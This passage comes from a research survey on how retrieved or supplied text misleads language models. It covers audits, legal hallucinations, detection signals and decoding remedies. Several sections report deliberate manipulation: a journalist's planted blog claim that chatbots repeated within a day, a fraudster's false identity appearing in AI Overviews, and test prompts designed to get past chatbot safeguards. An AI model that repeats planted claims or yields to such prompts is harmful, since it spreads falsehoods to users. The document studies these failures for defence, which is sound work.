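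The audit did not test the assistants without search, but its results can be compared with those of a similar BBC test from December 2024. The share of BBC answers with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37%, even though the earlier test used paid versions of three of the four assistants. No full follow-up seems to have appeared, and Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the 2025 figures in July 2026.

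Petrova (2026), in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries*, reports a newer analysis of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. It found that one claim in nine lacked support in the cited source. That figure measures whether the source supports the claim, not whether the claim is true. The audit *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) sensibly treats the quality of sources as a separate question.

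### Chatbots and false claims on the web

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, starts with false claims that are already spreading and checks whether chatbots repeat them. Its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that ten chatbots repeated such claims 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports a rate of just over 28% for eleven chatbots in January 2026.

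Over the first of those years, chatbots adopted live web search, and NewsGuard sees this as a cause of the increase. Its own data suggest a more complicated story. The EBU report quotes NewsGuard's finding that chatbots declined to answer 31% of the time in August 2024 and never in August 2025. If they answered 69% of the prompts in 2024 and 18% of all prompts produced a false claim, then the error rate among actual answers was

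18 / 69 ≈ 26%

On that count, errors rose from 26% to 35% of answers. About half of the reported rise would have happened if the chatbots had stopped declining to answer and otherwise stayed the same. Web search could explain the rest, but so could changes in the false claims tested from one audit to the next. Perplexity's results are hard to attribute to search, because it was built around web search from the start, yet The Decoder reports that it debunked every false claim in 2024 and repeated almost half in 2025.

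NewsGuard's rates don't apply to everyday questions. According to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025), NewsGuard uses neutral prompts, but also prompts that assume the claim is true and prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safeguards. The scores for single chatbots are also rough, since Gemini's 16.67% would be 5 answers out of 30.

A test from August 2026 had a more encouraging result. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and two NewsGuard researchers wrote 30 questions based on recent false narratives from China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots did "surprisingly well", but some AI summaries in search engines warranted more caution. This does not establish an improvement since January, because the claims and questions were different.

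Some audits count citations instead of errors. Euronews' *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (2026) covers one by the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders. Counting citations identifies the sources with certainty, but a chatbot can cite a propaganda outlet to reject its claim.

### Planted pages and other incidents

In May 2024, shortly after their US launch, AI Overviews advised people to put glue in pizza sauce and to eat a small rock every day. The search had found an old Reddit joke about the glue and a piece from the satirical newspaper *The Onion* about the rocks, and the model presented both as advice.

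Journalists have since tested the same weakness deliberately. OECD's incident record *ChatGPT and Gemini Spread Misinformation from Fabricated Blog* (2026) describes one such test, in which the BBC journalist Thomas Germain published a made-up claim about his talent for eating hot dogs. According to Futurism, Gemini, AI Overviews and ChatGPT were repeating the claim less than 24 hours later, but Claude was not.

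This example is trivial, but it is better evidence of cause than most audits provide. Germain had invented the claim, so models could not have learned it in training and their answers must have come from his page. But presumably no other pages on the subject contradicted his. The test therefore shows what happens when the only source is false, and a false claim can mislead a model more easily in that situation than in the controlled experiments, which used mixed sets of documents.

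Similar cases have turned up without a journalist arranging them:

- Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women*, reports an FBI allegation that AI Overviews repeated a fraudster's false identity as a professional American football player. He and a partner allegedly took $1.3 million from dozens of women. How much the summaries helped to convince them is unknown.
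- Elliott (2026), in *How Google and AI Nearly Made a Seasoned Reporter Spiral*, describes how Google's AI answers led him to think that he had missed something major in an investigation. The trail ended at a real company's fictional website. The phone numbers listed online for this supposed oil storage multinational also belonged to a baklava caterer and a taxi service.

German courts have dealt with a different kind of error. Bonk (2026) reports in *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers* that one court held Google responsible in June 2026 for statements in its summaries. Forrester (2026), in *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer*, counts two German courts that now treat such answers as the platform's own speech. He explains that a summary can merge true facts about different people or companies into a false statement about one of them. Removing bad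 pages from the search results would not help in that case, because no source is wrong.

Google has responded to planted pages by extending its spam policies to cover attempts to manipulate AI answers. Southern (2026), in *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard*, cites Cornell Tech research on why such a rule is hard to enforce at the source.

### Definitions in real products

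Two answers in Magesh and colleagues' legal audit are the closest field cases to the definition experiments. In one, Lexis+ AI was asked to define the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns defendants who were mistaken about the facts. It relied on a source that defines "moral turpitude", a similar-sounding but legally unrelated term. The search system supplied this off-target definition.

Lexis+ AI also confused the "equity clean-up doctrine", which lets certain courts settle additional legal issues in a case, with the "clean hands" doctrine, which denies help to a party that has acted in bad faith. It cited a real decision that discusses only clean hands. In both examples the definition was the answer itself, so they show that a product can get the definition of a legal term wrong, but not that the wrong definition then changed a verdict about something else, as happened in the contract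 questions.

None of the audits described here covers automated moderation or annotation, where a faulty label definition would do the most direct harm. Auditing these uses would require access that outsiders rarely have. A user can see that a platform removed a post, but not whether a model made the decision or which version of the policy it received.

### Why cause and frequency are hard to establish

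Even in the legal audit, total error rates don't show how many answers retrieval broke, because fixes offset breaks. If e₀ is the error rate without search and e₁ the rate with it, breaks as a share of all questions can lie anywhere in this range:

max(0, e₁ − e₀) ≤ share of breaks ≤ min(e₁, 1 − e₀)

GPT-4 hallucinated on 43% of questions and Westlaw's tool on 33%. If every answer without a hallucination counts as right, the share of questions that GPT-4 got right and the tool got wrong could be anywhere from 0 to 33%. Retrieval may have spoiled no correct answers, or it may have caused all of the tool's errors while fixing an even larger number of GPT-4's. Comparing the two systems question by question would narrow the range, though some of the changes would still come from other differences between them.

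Seeing which documents a system retrieved doesn't always reveal why it made an error. Lexis+ AI answered a question about bankruptcy deadlines with a case about tax court deadlines. The products list the documents they found but not the excerpts the model received, so Magesh and colleagues couldn't tell whether the excerpt lacked the key information or the model overlooked it.

Court records contain even less detail. In *U.S. v. Farris*, decided in April 2026, a US appeals court found false quotations from real authorities in a brief that a lawyer's staff had prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel. The court held the lawyer responsible for not checking, so it did not need to determine whether the search or the model had caused the errors.

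It is hard to estimate how often these errors occur, because nobody outside the companies has a random sample of real questions. Magesh and colleagues made their questions hard on purpose and state that the rates they report are not estimates for legal queries in general. Publicly known incidents are also a biased sample, because they get attention for being funny or expensive. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a tracker with 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. The increase could mean that the tools got worse, that more lawyers use them, or that judges check more often. Many of these matters may also involve chatbots that invented a case without any search.

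Such counts probably miss many errors in which the cited document is real. Anyone can look up whether a case exists, but finding out whether it supports a claim means reading it. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that evaluators should check for this support, including whether the authority applies to the court and date in question. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) found that the Westlaw and Lexis tools gave reasonable-sounding answers but often cited cases that did not stand for the stated principle, which the defender could tell only by reading the cases.

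## Tests of whether the failure can be detected

A person can read a source to check whether it supports a claim, but a system that answers thousands of questions needs a way to detect automatically, without an answer key, when a definition or passage is misleading it. The easiest signal to try is the model's own confidence.

### Stated confidence

Casanova and colleagues had their nine models give a confidence from 0 to 100 with every label. Average confidence hardly depended on whether the definition was the right one. It was 87.0% with no definition, 88.1% with the dataset's own definition, and between 85.0% and 90.6% with borrowed ones. CONDA's broad definition gave the lowest accuracy, yet average confidence was slightly higher with it (88.5%) than with the datasets' own definitions.

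The paper interprets this in two ways. Its results section calls the flat confidence a calibration failure, on the grounds that models should be less certain when instructions contradict their training. Its discussion section gives a better account, in which the number expresses how sure the model is *given the instructions*. The difference is between two probabilities:

what the model reports: P(label fits the definition | message, definition)

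what the moderator needs: P(label fits the game's policy | message, definition)

If the prompt defines toxicity as attacks on a protected group, "you play like a bot" is clearly not toxic, and a confidence of 95 is reasonable. The prompt contains nothing about the game's real rules that could lower that confidence.

Confidence is no better a guide to bad passages. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, tested four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They sorted the answers into ten bins by stated confidence and computed the *expected calibration error*:

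ECE = Σ (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

With real search results, the calibration error averaged between 0.41 and 0.58 over four sets of questions. A model that always claimed 90% confidence and was right 40% of the time would have an error of 0.5. The researchers then gave two of the models the correct passage plus two others. When the other two passages supported a wrong answer, calibration got much worse but average confidence stayed about the same. When the other two were irrelevant, confidence rose.

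*Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) found that models tended instead to be under-confident on most kinds of question when the prompt included one helpful passage. Therefore, subtracting a fixed amount from every stated confidence would not solve the problem.

A better measure of uncertainty might not detect the failure. *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG* (2025) proposes rules that such a measure should satisfy. Under one rule, uncertainty should fall when a retrieved passage changes the model's answer and supports the new one. The rules assume that the passage is true. If it is false, a measure that satisfied them would show more certainty about the wrong answer.

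### Asking the model again

DeepSeek V4 Flash got 229 of Wu and Xiao's 761 questions about specially defined vocabulary wrong when given no definition. Wu and Xiao then sampled ten more answers to each question. On 93 of the 229 (41%), all ten samples repeated the same wrong answer, so disagreement among the samples could not reveal the error.

Wu and Xiao measured how well each signal detects errors by its *AUROC*, the chance that it ranks a random wrong answer as riskier than a random right one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). On the 456 questions in this test, disagreement among samples and stated confidence both scored about 0.62. On common words with a new meaning, disagreement scored 0.56 and stated confidence 0.46. The 0.46 suggests that DeepSeek was slightly more confident when it was wrong, but a value this close to 0.5 may be chance.

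Sampling a model ten times shows how much its answers vary, but all ten samples come from the same prompt and lack the same information. If the usual meaning of "window" dominates, nearly every sample will start from that meaning. A second model is not an independent check either. On the shared questions, DeepSeek also made 78% of GPT-6-astra's errors, compared with the 29% expected if their errors were unrelated.

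Wu and Xiao found that confidence predicted errors much better once the definition was in the prompt. They tested Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI that reports a confidence score for its answers. Adding a paraphrase of the source definition raised the score's AUROC from 0.64 to 0.82 on the invented vocabulary and from 0.64 to 0.87 on contracts. A likely reason is that the definition removes many errors in which the model had no evidence against the wrong meaning. The remaining errors probably come more from the difficulty of the question, which can lower a model's confidence.

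This can happen even if the model's confidence never changes, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right with high confidence. It gets 20 wrong with equally high confidence because a definition is missing, and 10 wrong with low confidence because they are hard. A random error then has a one-in-three chance of being a hesitant one, which ranks as riskier than any right answer, and otherwise it ties:

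AUROC = (10 × 1 + 20 × 0.5) / 30 ≈ 0.67

If the definition corrects the 20 high-confidence errors, only the low-confidence errors remain and the AUROC is 1. Wu and Xiao likewise caution that the definition also changes which questions Jev gets wrong, so the rise in AUROC doesn't prove that Jev's confidence became more accurate.

A small model that had the answer key ranked DeepSeek's errors much better than DeepSeek's own signals did, with an AUROC of 0.85 on the same 456 questions. Such a model can help researchers choose hard test questions, but a live system has no answer key to give it.

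### Checking the definition itself

A system could also ask a model whether a definition is true before using it. Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026) tried this in *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* with 4,618 definitions from an international standard. They made a false version of each by deleting a phrase or, where that didn't work, by swapping some words for related ones. For instance, they cut "of a neural network" from the definition of a hyperparameter.

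| Model | Accepted the correct definition | Rejected it after a deletion | Rejected it after a word swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.6% | 48.4% | 83.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.8% | 91.6% | 98.3% |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 33.2% | 93.9% | 99.0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 32.9% | 87.2% | 96.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.2% | 89.6% | 95.5% |
| GPT-5.2, without reasoning | 16.3% | 94.4% | 98.7% |

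Every model except Opus 4.6 rejected nearly all the false definitions, but also most of the correct ones, so their rejections are weak evidence that a definition is false. If one definition in ten were false, only about 11% of the definitions that GPT-5.2 rejected without reasoning would be false, compared with 22% for Opus 4.6.

The test may be too hard in one respect, because the printed prompt has no separate place for the term itself, and a model may have had to judge a definition without knowing what it was meant to define. The word swaps, however, may be too easy to spot. One altered definition describes an ontology as a "logical structure of the relation used to describe a domain of aspects", which a model could reject just because it is badly written.

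Deletions matter more for judgement tasks, because removing a qualifier usually makes a definition too broad. They were also harder to notice, and accounted for 62 of the 69 false definitions that every model accepted. The altered definition of standby redundancy, for example, left out the condition that the failure must occur "in a primary element". GPT-5.2 included the missing condition in its own explanation and accepted the definition.

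This kind of check compares a definition with general knowledge, which is the wrong standard for a contract. A model would probably flag a definition of "Trademarks" as the names in Exhibit A, but it would accept a self-written definition that gives the ordinary meaning.

Where a structured reference exists, checking against it avoids that problem. *From Fluent Text to Ontology-Compatible Definitions* (Feng, Chu and colleagues, 2026) does this for biomedical ontologies, which are databases of terms and the relations between them. The system turns a generated definition into relations, such as "part of" a certain structure, and looks up each relation and structure in the ontology. An automatic reasoner then tests whether the result contradicts the ontology's rules. The paper illustrates the need for these checks with a fluent definition that closely matches the reference but names the pterygoid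 bone instead of the sphenoid bone. A measure of similar wording would still score that definition highly.

Their results also show that a model's definitions can move closer to the reference wording without becoming more correct. Training Llama-3.1-8B on ontology definitions raised the word overlap between its definitions of 96 anatomical terms and the reference definitions from 0.41 to 0.48. But the number of definitions that failed the lookup rose from 17 to 21, an increase small enough to be due to chance.

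A lookup can fail because of the step that extracts relations, even when the definition is correct. For one set of disease terms, 67% of an untrained model's definitions failed, but the extraction step found any of the ontology's own relations for only 17% of the terms. A wrong definition can also pass the lookup if, for example, it names a different bone that exists. Only the reasoner could detect that error, and it found contradictions in at most 3% of the definitions that reached it.

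Software that compares two versions of a text can fail to detect small factual changes. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) used an entailment model, which predicts whether one text follows from another, to screen updates for silently changed facts. The model's AUROC was 0.18, far worse than guessing, because it classified a near-copy with one altered fact as following from the original.

### Checking how well the text fits

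Even a true definition may not fit the model or the task. Casanova and colleagues measure part of this with *definition-specific familiarity*. They ask a model to explain in its own words what makes content toxic, then compare its explanation with the dataset's definition. Six programs turn both texts into vectors, and the score is the average similarity:

familiarity = (1/6) × Σ similarity(model's explanation, dataset's definition)

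Across 54 pairings of nine models and six datasets, the score correlated with accuracy at 0.74 when the prompt contained no definition. Much of this correlation came from differences between datasets. With the dataset held constant, the correlation was 0.41, so the score accounted for about 17% (0.41²) of the remaining variation in accuracy.

The score is easy to compute because it needs no labelled messages, and it may help someone choose a model for a given policy. It is much less useful for detecting whether a definition in the prompt is misleading. Once the prompt included the dataset's definition, the correlation fell to 0.25, which could be chance (p = 0.085). The score also can't flag single messages. If the moderator has written the wrong definition, a high score only means that the model has made the same mistake. And since the score measures similarity of wording and topic, it may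 miss a small change that matters, such as "Exhibit B" replacing "Exhibit A".

The corresponding check for retrieved passages is whether they contain enough information to answer the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls a context sufficient if some plausible answer to the question follows from it. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to say which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that he took the train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient. Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with human labels of sufficiency on 93% of 115 difficult cases.

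Models are much worse at detecting missing evidence when they are also answering the question. Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, told 12 open models to reply "unanswerable" when the documents lacked the answer. The models still answered between 40% and 99% of such questions. A separate scorer built from small components compared sufficient and insufficient evidence from the same example. It ranked the sufficient set higher 84% of the time, compared with 78% for a frontier model.

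Such results depend heavily on which unanswerable questions the test uses, and also on how it is labelled. Counting how many of a question's words appear in the passage separates answerable questions from unrelated ones almost perfectly (0.99), but does little better than chance (0.57) when people write unanswerable questions about the same passage. In *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels* (2026), one model's score for detecting missing evidence was close to chance under the standard relevance labels but 0.72 under labels that reflected what the passages contained.

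A sufficiency check also rejects some evidence that is sufficient. The judge in *S2G-RAG* (2026) classified 31.6% of sufficient evidence as insufficient, though it wrongly approved only 6.4% of insufficient evidence. Even when the evidence is insufficient, the answer may still be correct. The models Joren and colleagues tested answered 35–62% of questions correctly without sufficient context.

The more basic limit is that a context can count as sufficient even when the answer it supports is wrong. Joren and colleagues deliberately allow this because the correct answer isn't available to a live system. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, gave three models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters the same questions, either with the answer missing from the context or with one passage altered to support a wrong answer. The prompt told the models to abstain if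 the context lacked enough information. They answered at most 1% of the questions when the answer was missing, but 41.6% when the passage was misleading. Answering in the second case was consistent with the prompt, because the misleading passage did contain enough information to answer.

### Comparing answers with and without the text

Setiawan also tested whether a model's answer from memory could serve as a warning. The model first answers from the passages and then from memory. If it is at least 50% confident in the answer from memory and the two answers differ, the system abstains. In a variant, an entailment model checks whether any passage contradicts the answer from memory. The last column covers questions that the models, when told to abstain if necessary, got right with good passages.

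| Check | Answered despite a misleading passage | Right answers withheld with good passages |
|---|---|---|
| none | 58.2% | 0.2% |
| told to abstain if information is missing | 41.6% | 0% (by definition) |
| told to reason about sufficiency first | 37.8% | 5.3% |
| comparison with the answer from memory | 13.3% | 49.8% |
| entailment check of the answer from memory | 14.0% | 31.0% |

Comparing the model's answers with and without the added text blocked most of the misled answers but also half of the right ones. It blocked so many right answers because the answer changes both when the text corrects a mistake and when it introduces one, and the two cases can't be distinguished without an answer key.

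The share of flips that are breaks depends on the text. In Wu and Xiao's invented vocabulary, if every fix or break had raised an alarm, 97% of the alarms would have been false with the source definition, which rarely broke an answer. With the self-written definition, nearly half would have been justified. Interpreting a flip therefore requires knowing how reliable the text is, which the comparison was meant to establish.

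Comparing a model's answers with and without the text also misses errors that the text leaves in place. Most of DeepSeek's errors with its self-written definitions were on questions it had already got wrong. The comparison detects those errors only if DeepSeek changed from one wrong answer to another.

The method works best when the model knows a lot about the subject, but in Setiawan's experiment the models usually didn't. From memory, they correctly answered only 12% of the questions with misleading passages. On one set of questions, the smallest model declined to answer from memory 95% of the time, so the comparison could rarely be made. When a model's memory contained the same error as the passage, the entailment check missed it. Larger models should do better on well-known facts. In *When Context Misleads* (2026), four open models answered 73–93% of the questions in one collection from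 memory, but only 39–61% in another.

When a model switches from a definite answer to "Not enough information", this suggests a failed search, as with Fasolino's question about Colin Kaepernick's team. A switch between two definite answers is harder to interpret because it doesn't show which one is wrong. The content of the text may not even have caused the switch, since repeated runs and meaningless filler also change some answers.

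### Reading the conflict from inside the model

A *probe* may reveal a conflict without a second answer from the model. It is a small classifier that predicts a property of the input from the model's hidden state, the list of numbers the model computes at some layer. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies the hidden state by a table of learned weights. According to *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning* (2026), high accuracy with a linear probe indicates that the network represents the conflict in a simple, direct form.

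*Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) found that statements that agreed with a model's knowledge and statements that conflicted with it produced hidden states in two separable clusters. Probes trained on one kind of data also worked on retrieved text. But because the probes detect conflict with the model's knowledge rather than error, they could flag a correct definition of "Trademarks" that departs from the usual meaning, just as they could a false one. A comparison of answers would have the same problem.

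A probe's high accuracy can also be misleading. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) points out that the wording of a question may be enough to predict whether a model knows the answer. For example, if all the questions the model can't answer concern events after its training, a probe could succeed by recognising recent dates. The study therefore compares each probe with a classifier that is given only the question, a control it describes as rare.

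### The signals compared

Only checks against an outside source directly test whether the added text is correct. The other signals measure the model's certainty, its agreement with the text, or whether the text contains an answer.

| Signal | What it needs | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | one extra line in the answer | hard questions, once the right definition is present | wrong definitions that are easy to apply |
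| Repeated sampling | several runs | unstable answers | errors that recur every time |
| Asking a model if a definition is true | one extra call | swapped words, with many false alarms | deleted qualifiers; meanings private to a document |
| Lookup in a structured reference | a database of terms and relations | names and relations that don't exist | a real but wrong entity that breaks no rule |
| Definition familiarity | the definition and a few prompts | a model whose own concept differs from the policy | a wrong definition that the model agrees with; errors on single messages |
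| Sufficiency check | the question and the passages | missing information | false passages that contain an answer |
| Answers with and without the text | a second run and good knowledge of the subject | every break, but mixed with fixes | errors that memory and text share |
| Probe of hidden states | access to the model's internals and labelled training data | conflict between text and memory | which side of the conflict is right |

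## Tests of ways to prevent the failure

A live system has no reliable way to distinguish misleading text from helpful text, so a remedy that reduces the influence of misleading text tends to reduce the influence of helpful text too. A fair test therefore tries each remedy on both kinds of text.

### Choosing what goes into the prompt

The most direct remedy is to put better text in the prompt. A stronger search engine finds more passages that contain the answer, but the irrelevant ones it returns are more distracting. It can also reinforce a mistake in the question. Someone who asks why toothpaste cures pimples will mostly get pages that support the claim, because search engines favour pages that resemble the question. *Beyond Semantic Relevance* (2026) trains a reranker to favour pages that correct such mistakes. Accuracy on questions with a false premise reached 52.6%, about 12 points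 higher than with a standard reranker. Much of that gain may not need special training, since GPT-4o came within 1.6 points when it ranked the pages itself. The advantage over the standard reranker shrank to 3.7 points when Llama 3, which was not used in training, wrote the answers.

For contracts, the missing text is often a definition that ordinary search does not find. Wu and Xiao added the contract's own definition of every defined term they detected, and accuracy on 1,200 questions rose from 82.1% with search alone to 88.2%. A more selective version added only the definitions that a small model scored as important. It reached 87.1%, correcting 93 answers that search alone got wrong but missing 33 that search alone got right. The scoring used the answer keys, including the key to the question under test, so the 87.1% is probably too high. Adding every detected definition did slightly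 better and needs no answer key.

Extra definitions help less when a question doesn't depend on a special term. On Reddit, the selected definitions corrected 92 wrong judgements and introduced 5 for glossary terms, but corrected 14 and introduced 19 for ordinary words. The difference between 14 and 19 could be chance. Wu and Xiao also found that a glossary can lead a model to apply a special meaning to a word used in its ordinary sense, and that stating the glossary's scope prevents some of these errors. They advise storing each definition with its source, its scope and links to whatever it refers to, such as the Exhibit A needed to understand a definition of "Trademarks".

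### Telling the model to distrust the text

A simpler remedy is to warn the model. *When Context Misleads* tested a prompt that told models to treat the context as possibly misleading and to put the factually correct answer first. Qwen2.5-14B correctly answered 91.5% of the questions in the NQ-Swap collection from memory. When it was given the warning and a passage in which the researchers had swapped the right answer for a wrong one, it got 42.0% right. Across three collections of this kind, 57.9% of answers followed the false passage.

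The warning did have some effect on another collection, CounterFact. Qwen2.5-14B always gave the false passage's answer when the prompt told it to follow the passage strictly, but 36.0% of its answers were correct with the warning. The warning also did not reduce accuracy when the passages were right. Average accuracy on three ordinary collections was 86.2% with the warning and 85.9% with the strict instruction. A warning therefore seems worth adding, but it does not prevent most of the errors.

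One possible reason is that the warning asks the model to compare the passage with its own knowledge, but the model never writes down what it would have answered without the passage. Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*, tested a prompt that adds this step. The model first drafts an answer from memory, and the draft then goes into the prompt beside the retrieved passages. They gave 11 models 1,500 questions with 5 to 100 passages from Wikipedia, and measured the *no-degradation rate*, the share of trials in which retrieval did not make the answer worse:

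no-degradation rate = 1 − breaks / trials

With an ordinary prompt, every model scored above 80%. The draft made models more robust, but it also limited how much they gained from retrieval. One would expect this if a draft works like a definition the model wrote itself, since a wrong draft puts the model's own mistake into the prompt.

The no-degradation rate is the share of all trials in which retrieval doesn't turn a right answer wrong, so a model that ignored every passage would score 100%. Because the trials include questions the model got wrong without retrieval, a model that knows less can score higher even if it loses a larger share of its right answers. Suppose one model knows 70% of the answers and retrieval breaks a tenth of them, while another knows 30% and loses a fifth. The first scores 93% and the second 94%. This helps explain why Llama-3-70B was less robust than the 8-billion-parameter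 version on this measure.

Prompting a model to reason explicitly about which source to trust did badly in *When Context Misleads*, where Qwen2.5-14B scored 9.5% on NQ-Swap. But the model also scored below its no-context result on all five other collections, including those with correct passages, so many replies may simply have failed to match the short answers the scoring expected.

### Strengthening the text during generation

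Other remedies leave the prompt alone and change how the system picks each token. The best-known was built for the opposite problem, models that pay too little attention to the text. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, introduced *context-aware decoding*, which computes each token's probability with and without the text and exaggerates the difference:

p(token) ∝ p_with(token) × (p_with(token) / p_without(token))^α

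The method multiplies the text's effect on the log-odds by 1 + α, so α = 0 gives ordinary generation and a larger α favours tokens that the text made more likely. It improved the factual accuracy of LLaMA's summaries by 14.3%, and was especially good at overriding what a model had learned when the text contradicted that learning.

The formula works the same way whether the text is true or false. Suppose a model gives Canberra a probability of 0.9 as the capital of Australia and Sydney 0.1, and a false passage changes these to 0.7 and 0.3. Canberra is still the more likely answer. With α = 1, Canberra's score becomes 0.7 × (0.7 / 0.9) ≈ 0.54 and Sydney's becomes 0.3 × (0.3 / 0.1) = 0.9, so Sydney scores higher, an error that ordinary generation would probably have avoided.

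Context-aware decoding can also replace a right answer with a wrong one when the passage is true. *Accept or Repair* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a passage about the two longest winning streaks of a women's basketball team, the longest being 111 games. Asked how many games in a row the team had won, Qwen3-8B answered "111" with normal decoding and "two" with context-aware decoding. Invented probabilities show how this can happen. If "111" has a probability of 0.8 both with and without the passage, its score stays at 0.8. If the passage raises "two" from 0.01 to 0.15, a 15-fold increase, its score is 0.15 × 15 = 2.25. The method thus penalises an answer for being already probable without the passage, and Lee and colleagues found larger losses where the model was more confident without it.

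The researchers compared several methods on six models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. On altered passages, an answer counts as correct if it matches the *passage*, even where that contradicts the facts. The last two columns show each method's fixes and breaks relative to an ordinary answer to the same prompt, not relative to the answer without context.

| Method | Score, altered passages | Score, true passages | Wrong answers made right, altered passages | Right answers made wrong, true passages |
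|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary generation | 60.3 | 74.7 | | |
| told to answer only from the passage | 62.5 | 74.6 | 9.3% | 3.7% |
| context-aware decoding | 68.1 | 72.6 | 22.0% | 12.2% |
| both of these together | 69.9 | 71.1 | 28.0% | 15.8% |
| No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding | 60.6 | 74.8 | 1.2% | 0.9% |
| Accept-or-Repair | 72.8 | 77.0 | 31.2% | 0.0% |

*No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (2026) ignores the text when the model is confident without it, uses the text normally when the model is confident with it, and exaggerates the difference the text makes only when the model is confident in neither case. Its experiments suggest that the exaggeration is rarely needed. In Lee and colleagues' test, the method had little effect, good or bad.

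Lee and colleagues' own method, Accept-or-Repair, keeps an ordinary answer if its words occur in the passage. If they don't, it tries up to two replacements from contrastive methods and rejects any that repeat the model's answer from memory when the passage favours another. It spoiled only 4 of 24,639 right answers on true passages, and it processes 1.71 times as many tokens as ordinary generation. The method is good at making a model follow its source, but when the passage is misleading, the gain in the first column means more misled answers. Lee and colleagues warn that an answer supported by a passage is not necessarily true.

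Context-aware decoding can fail even when the model should follow the document. Wu and Xiao tested it with Qwen2.5-14B on 1,200 contract questions with ordinary search results, and accuracy fell by 2.8 points, from 74.7% to 71.9% (95% interval: 1.0 to 4.4 points). They don't establish the cause, but a plausible one is that the passages often lacked the definition, and giving more weight to a clause that mentions "Trademarks" cannot supply the term's meaning. Adding selected definitions raised accuracy with ordinary generation to 81.8%, and context-aware decoding then made no clear difference (81.6%).

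### Choosing between text and memory

*Intent-guided decoding*, which *When Context Misleads* introduced, can push the answer in either direction. It works in three steps:

1. The model processes the user's full prompt, a prompt that tells it to follow the most relevant snippet of the text, and three prompts that ask for an answer from memory.
2. The system compares a draft answer from the snippet with one from memory. It returns the memory answer at once if the memory prompts rate it at least three times as likely (averaged per token), the full prompt does not favour the snippet's answer, and the answers from memory largely agree with each other.
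3. Otherwise, the system generates an answer token by token, using

p(token) ∝ p_user(token) × (p_snippet(token) / p_memory(token))^λ

A positive λ favours the snippet and a negative one favours memory. When the snippet and memory predict similar tokens, λ is close to zero and the user's prompt determines the output. When their predictions differ, the sign of λ depends on how confident each prediction is and on a setting for what the user wants. The system starts with 90% trust in the snippet if the user asked for an answer from the document, and 30% if the user asked for the truth. It then shrinks λ if the snippet poorly supports its answer, or if the memory prompts give conflicting results.

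The table shows accuracy for Qwen2.5-14B with the truth setting.

| Questions | From memory | With text | With text and intent-guided decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Swap (false passages) | 91.5% | 42.0% | 77.0% |
| CounterFact (false passages) | 92.8% | 36.0% | 89.4% |
| ConflictBank (false passages) | 61.2% | 12.0% | 55.4% |
| Natural Questions (correct passages) | 37.2% | 74.2% | 70.8% |
| TriviaQA (correct passages) | 65.6% | 90.2% | 85.6% |
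| SQuAD (correct passages) | 31.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% |

On NQ-Swap, the method recovered 35 of the 49.5 points lost to the false passages, or 71%. These figures are less precise than the paper's reported 500 questions per collection would suggest. A result of 91.5% is not a whole number of questions out of 500, and all the NQ-Swap results fit a set of 200.

With correct passages, the method lost between 3.4 and 6.4 points. Whether that is a good trade depends on how often the text misleads. The average gain with false passages is 43.9 points and the average loss with correct ones is 4.8, so the method raises overall accuracy if the share of misleading text is above

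4.8 / (4.8 + 43.9) ≈ 10%

The same calculation gives thresholds between 5% and 14% for the five models in the study. A company that searches its own well-kept manuals may be below that range, while one that searches the open web for disputed claims may be well above it. The threshold would also be higher for obscure questions, because the method can only recover an answer that the model already knows. A stable memory is also important. In a further test, Qwen2.5-14B's average accuracy with false passages fell from 73.7% to 54.5% when the system used one memory prompt instead of three.

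The setting also has to match the task. If a contract defines "Trademarks" in its own way, the truth setting would push the model back towards the usual meaning. The document setting raised the rate at which Qwen2.5-14B followed NQ-Swap's altered passages from 63.0% to 81.0%. Following the text would be right for the contract, but wrong for a web page with a false claim.

### Training on distractors

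A developer can also train a model to handle bad text. Amiraz and colleagues trained two Llama models on 800 questions with five passages each. In half the examples, one passage contained the answer and the other four were the most distracting available, as measured by how rarely a model abstains after reading them. In the other half, all five passages were distractors, but the models were still trained to give the right answer. For comparison, they trained copies of the models on ordinary search results. The table shows accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B.

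| Training | Natural Questions: answer missing from passages | Answer present | Overall | PopQA: answer missing from passages | Answer present | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 12.8 | 56.7 | 40.3 | 8.7 | 61.3 | 39.3 |
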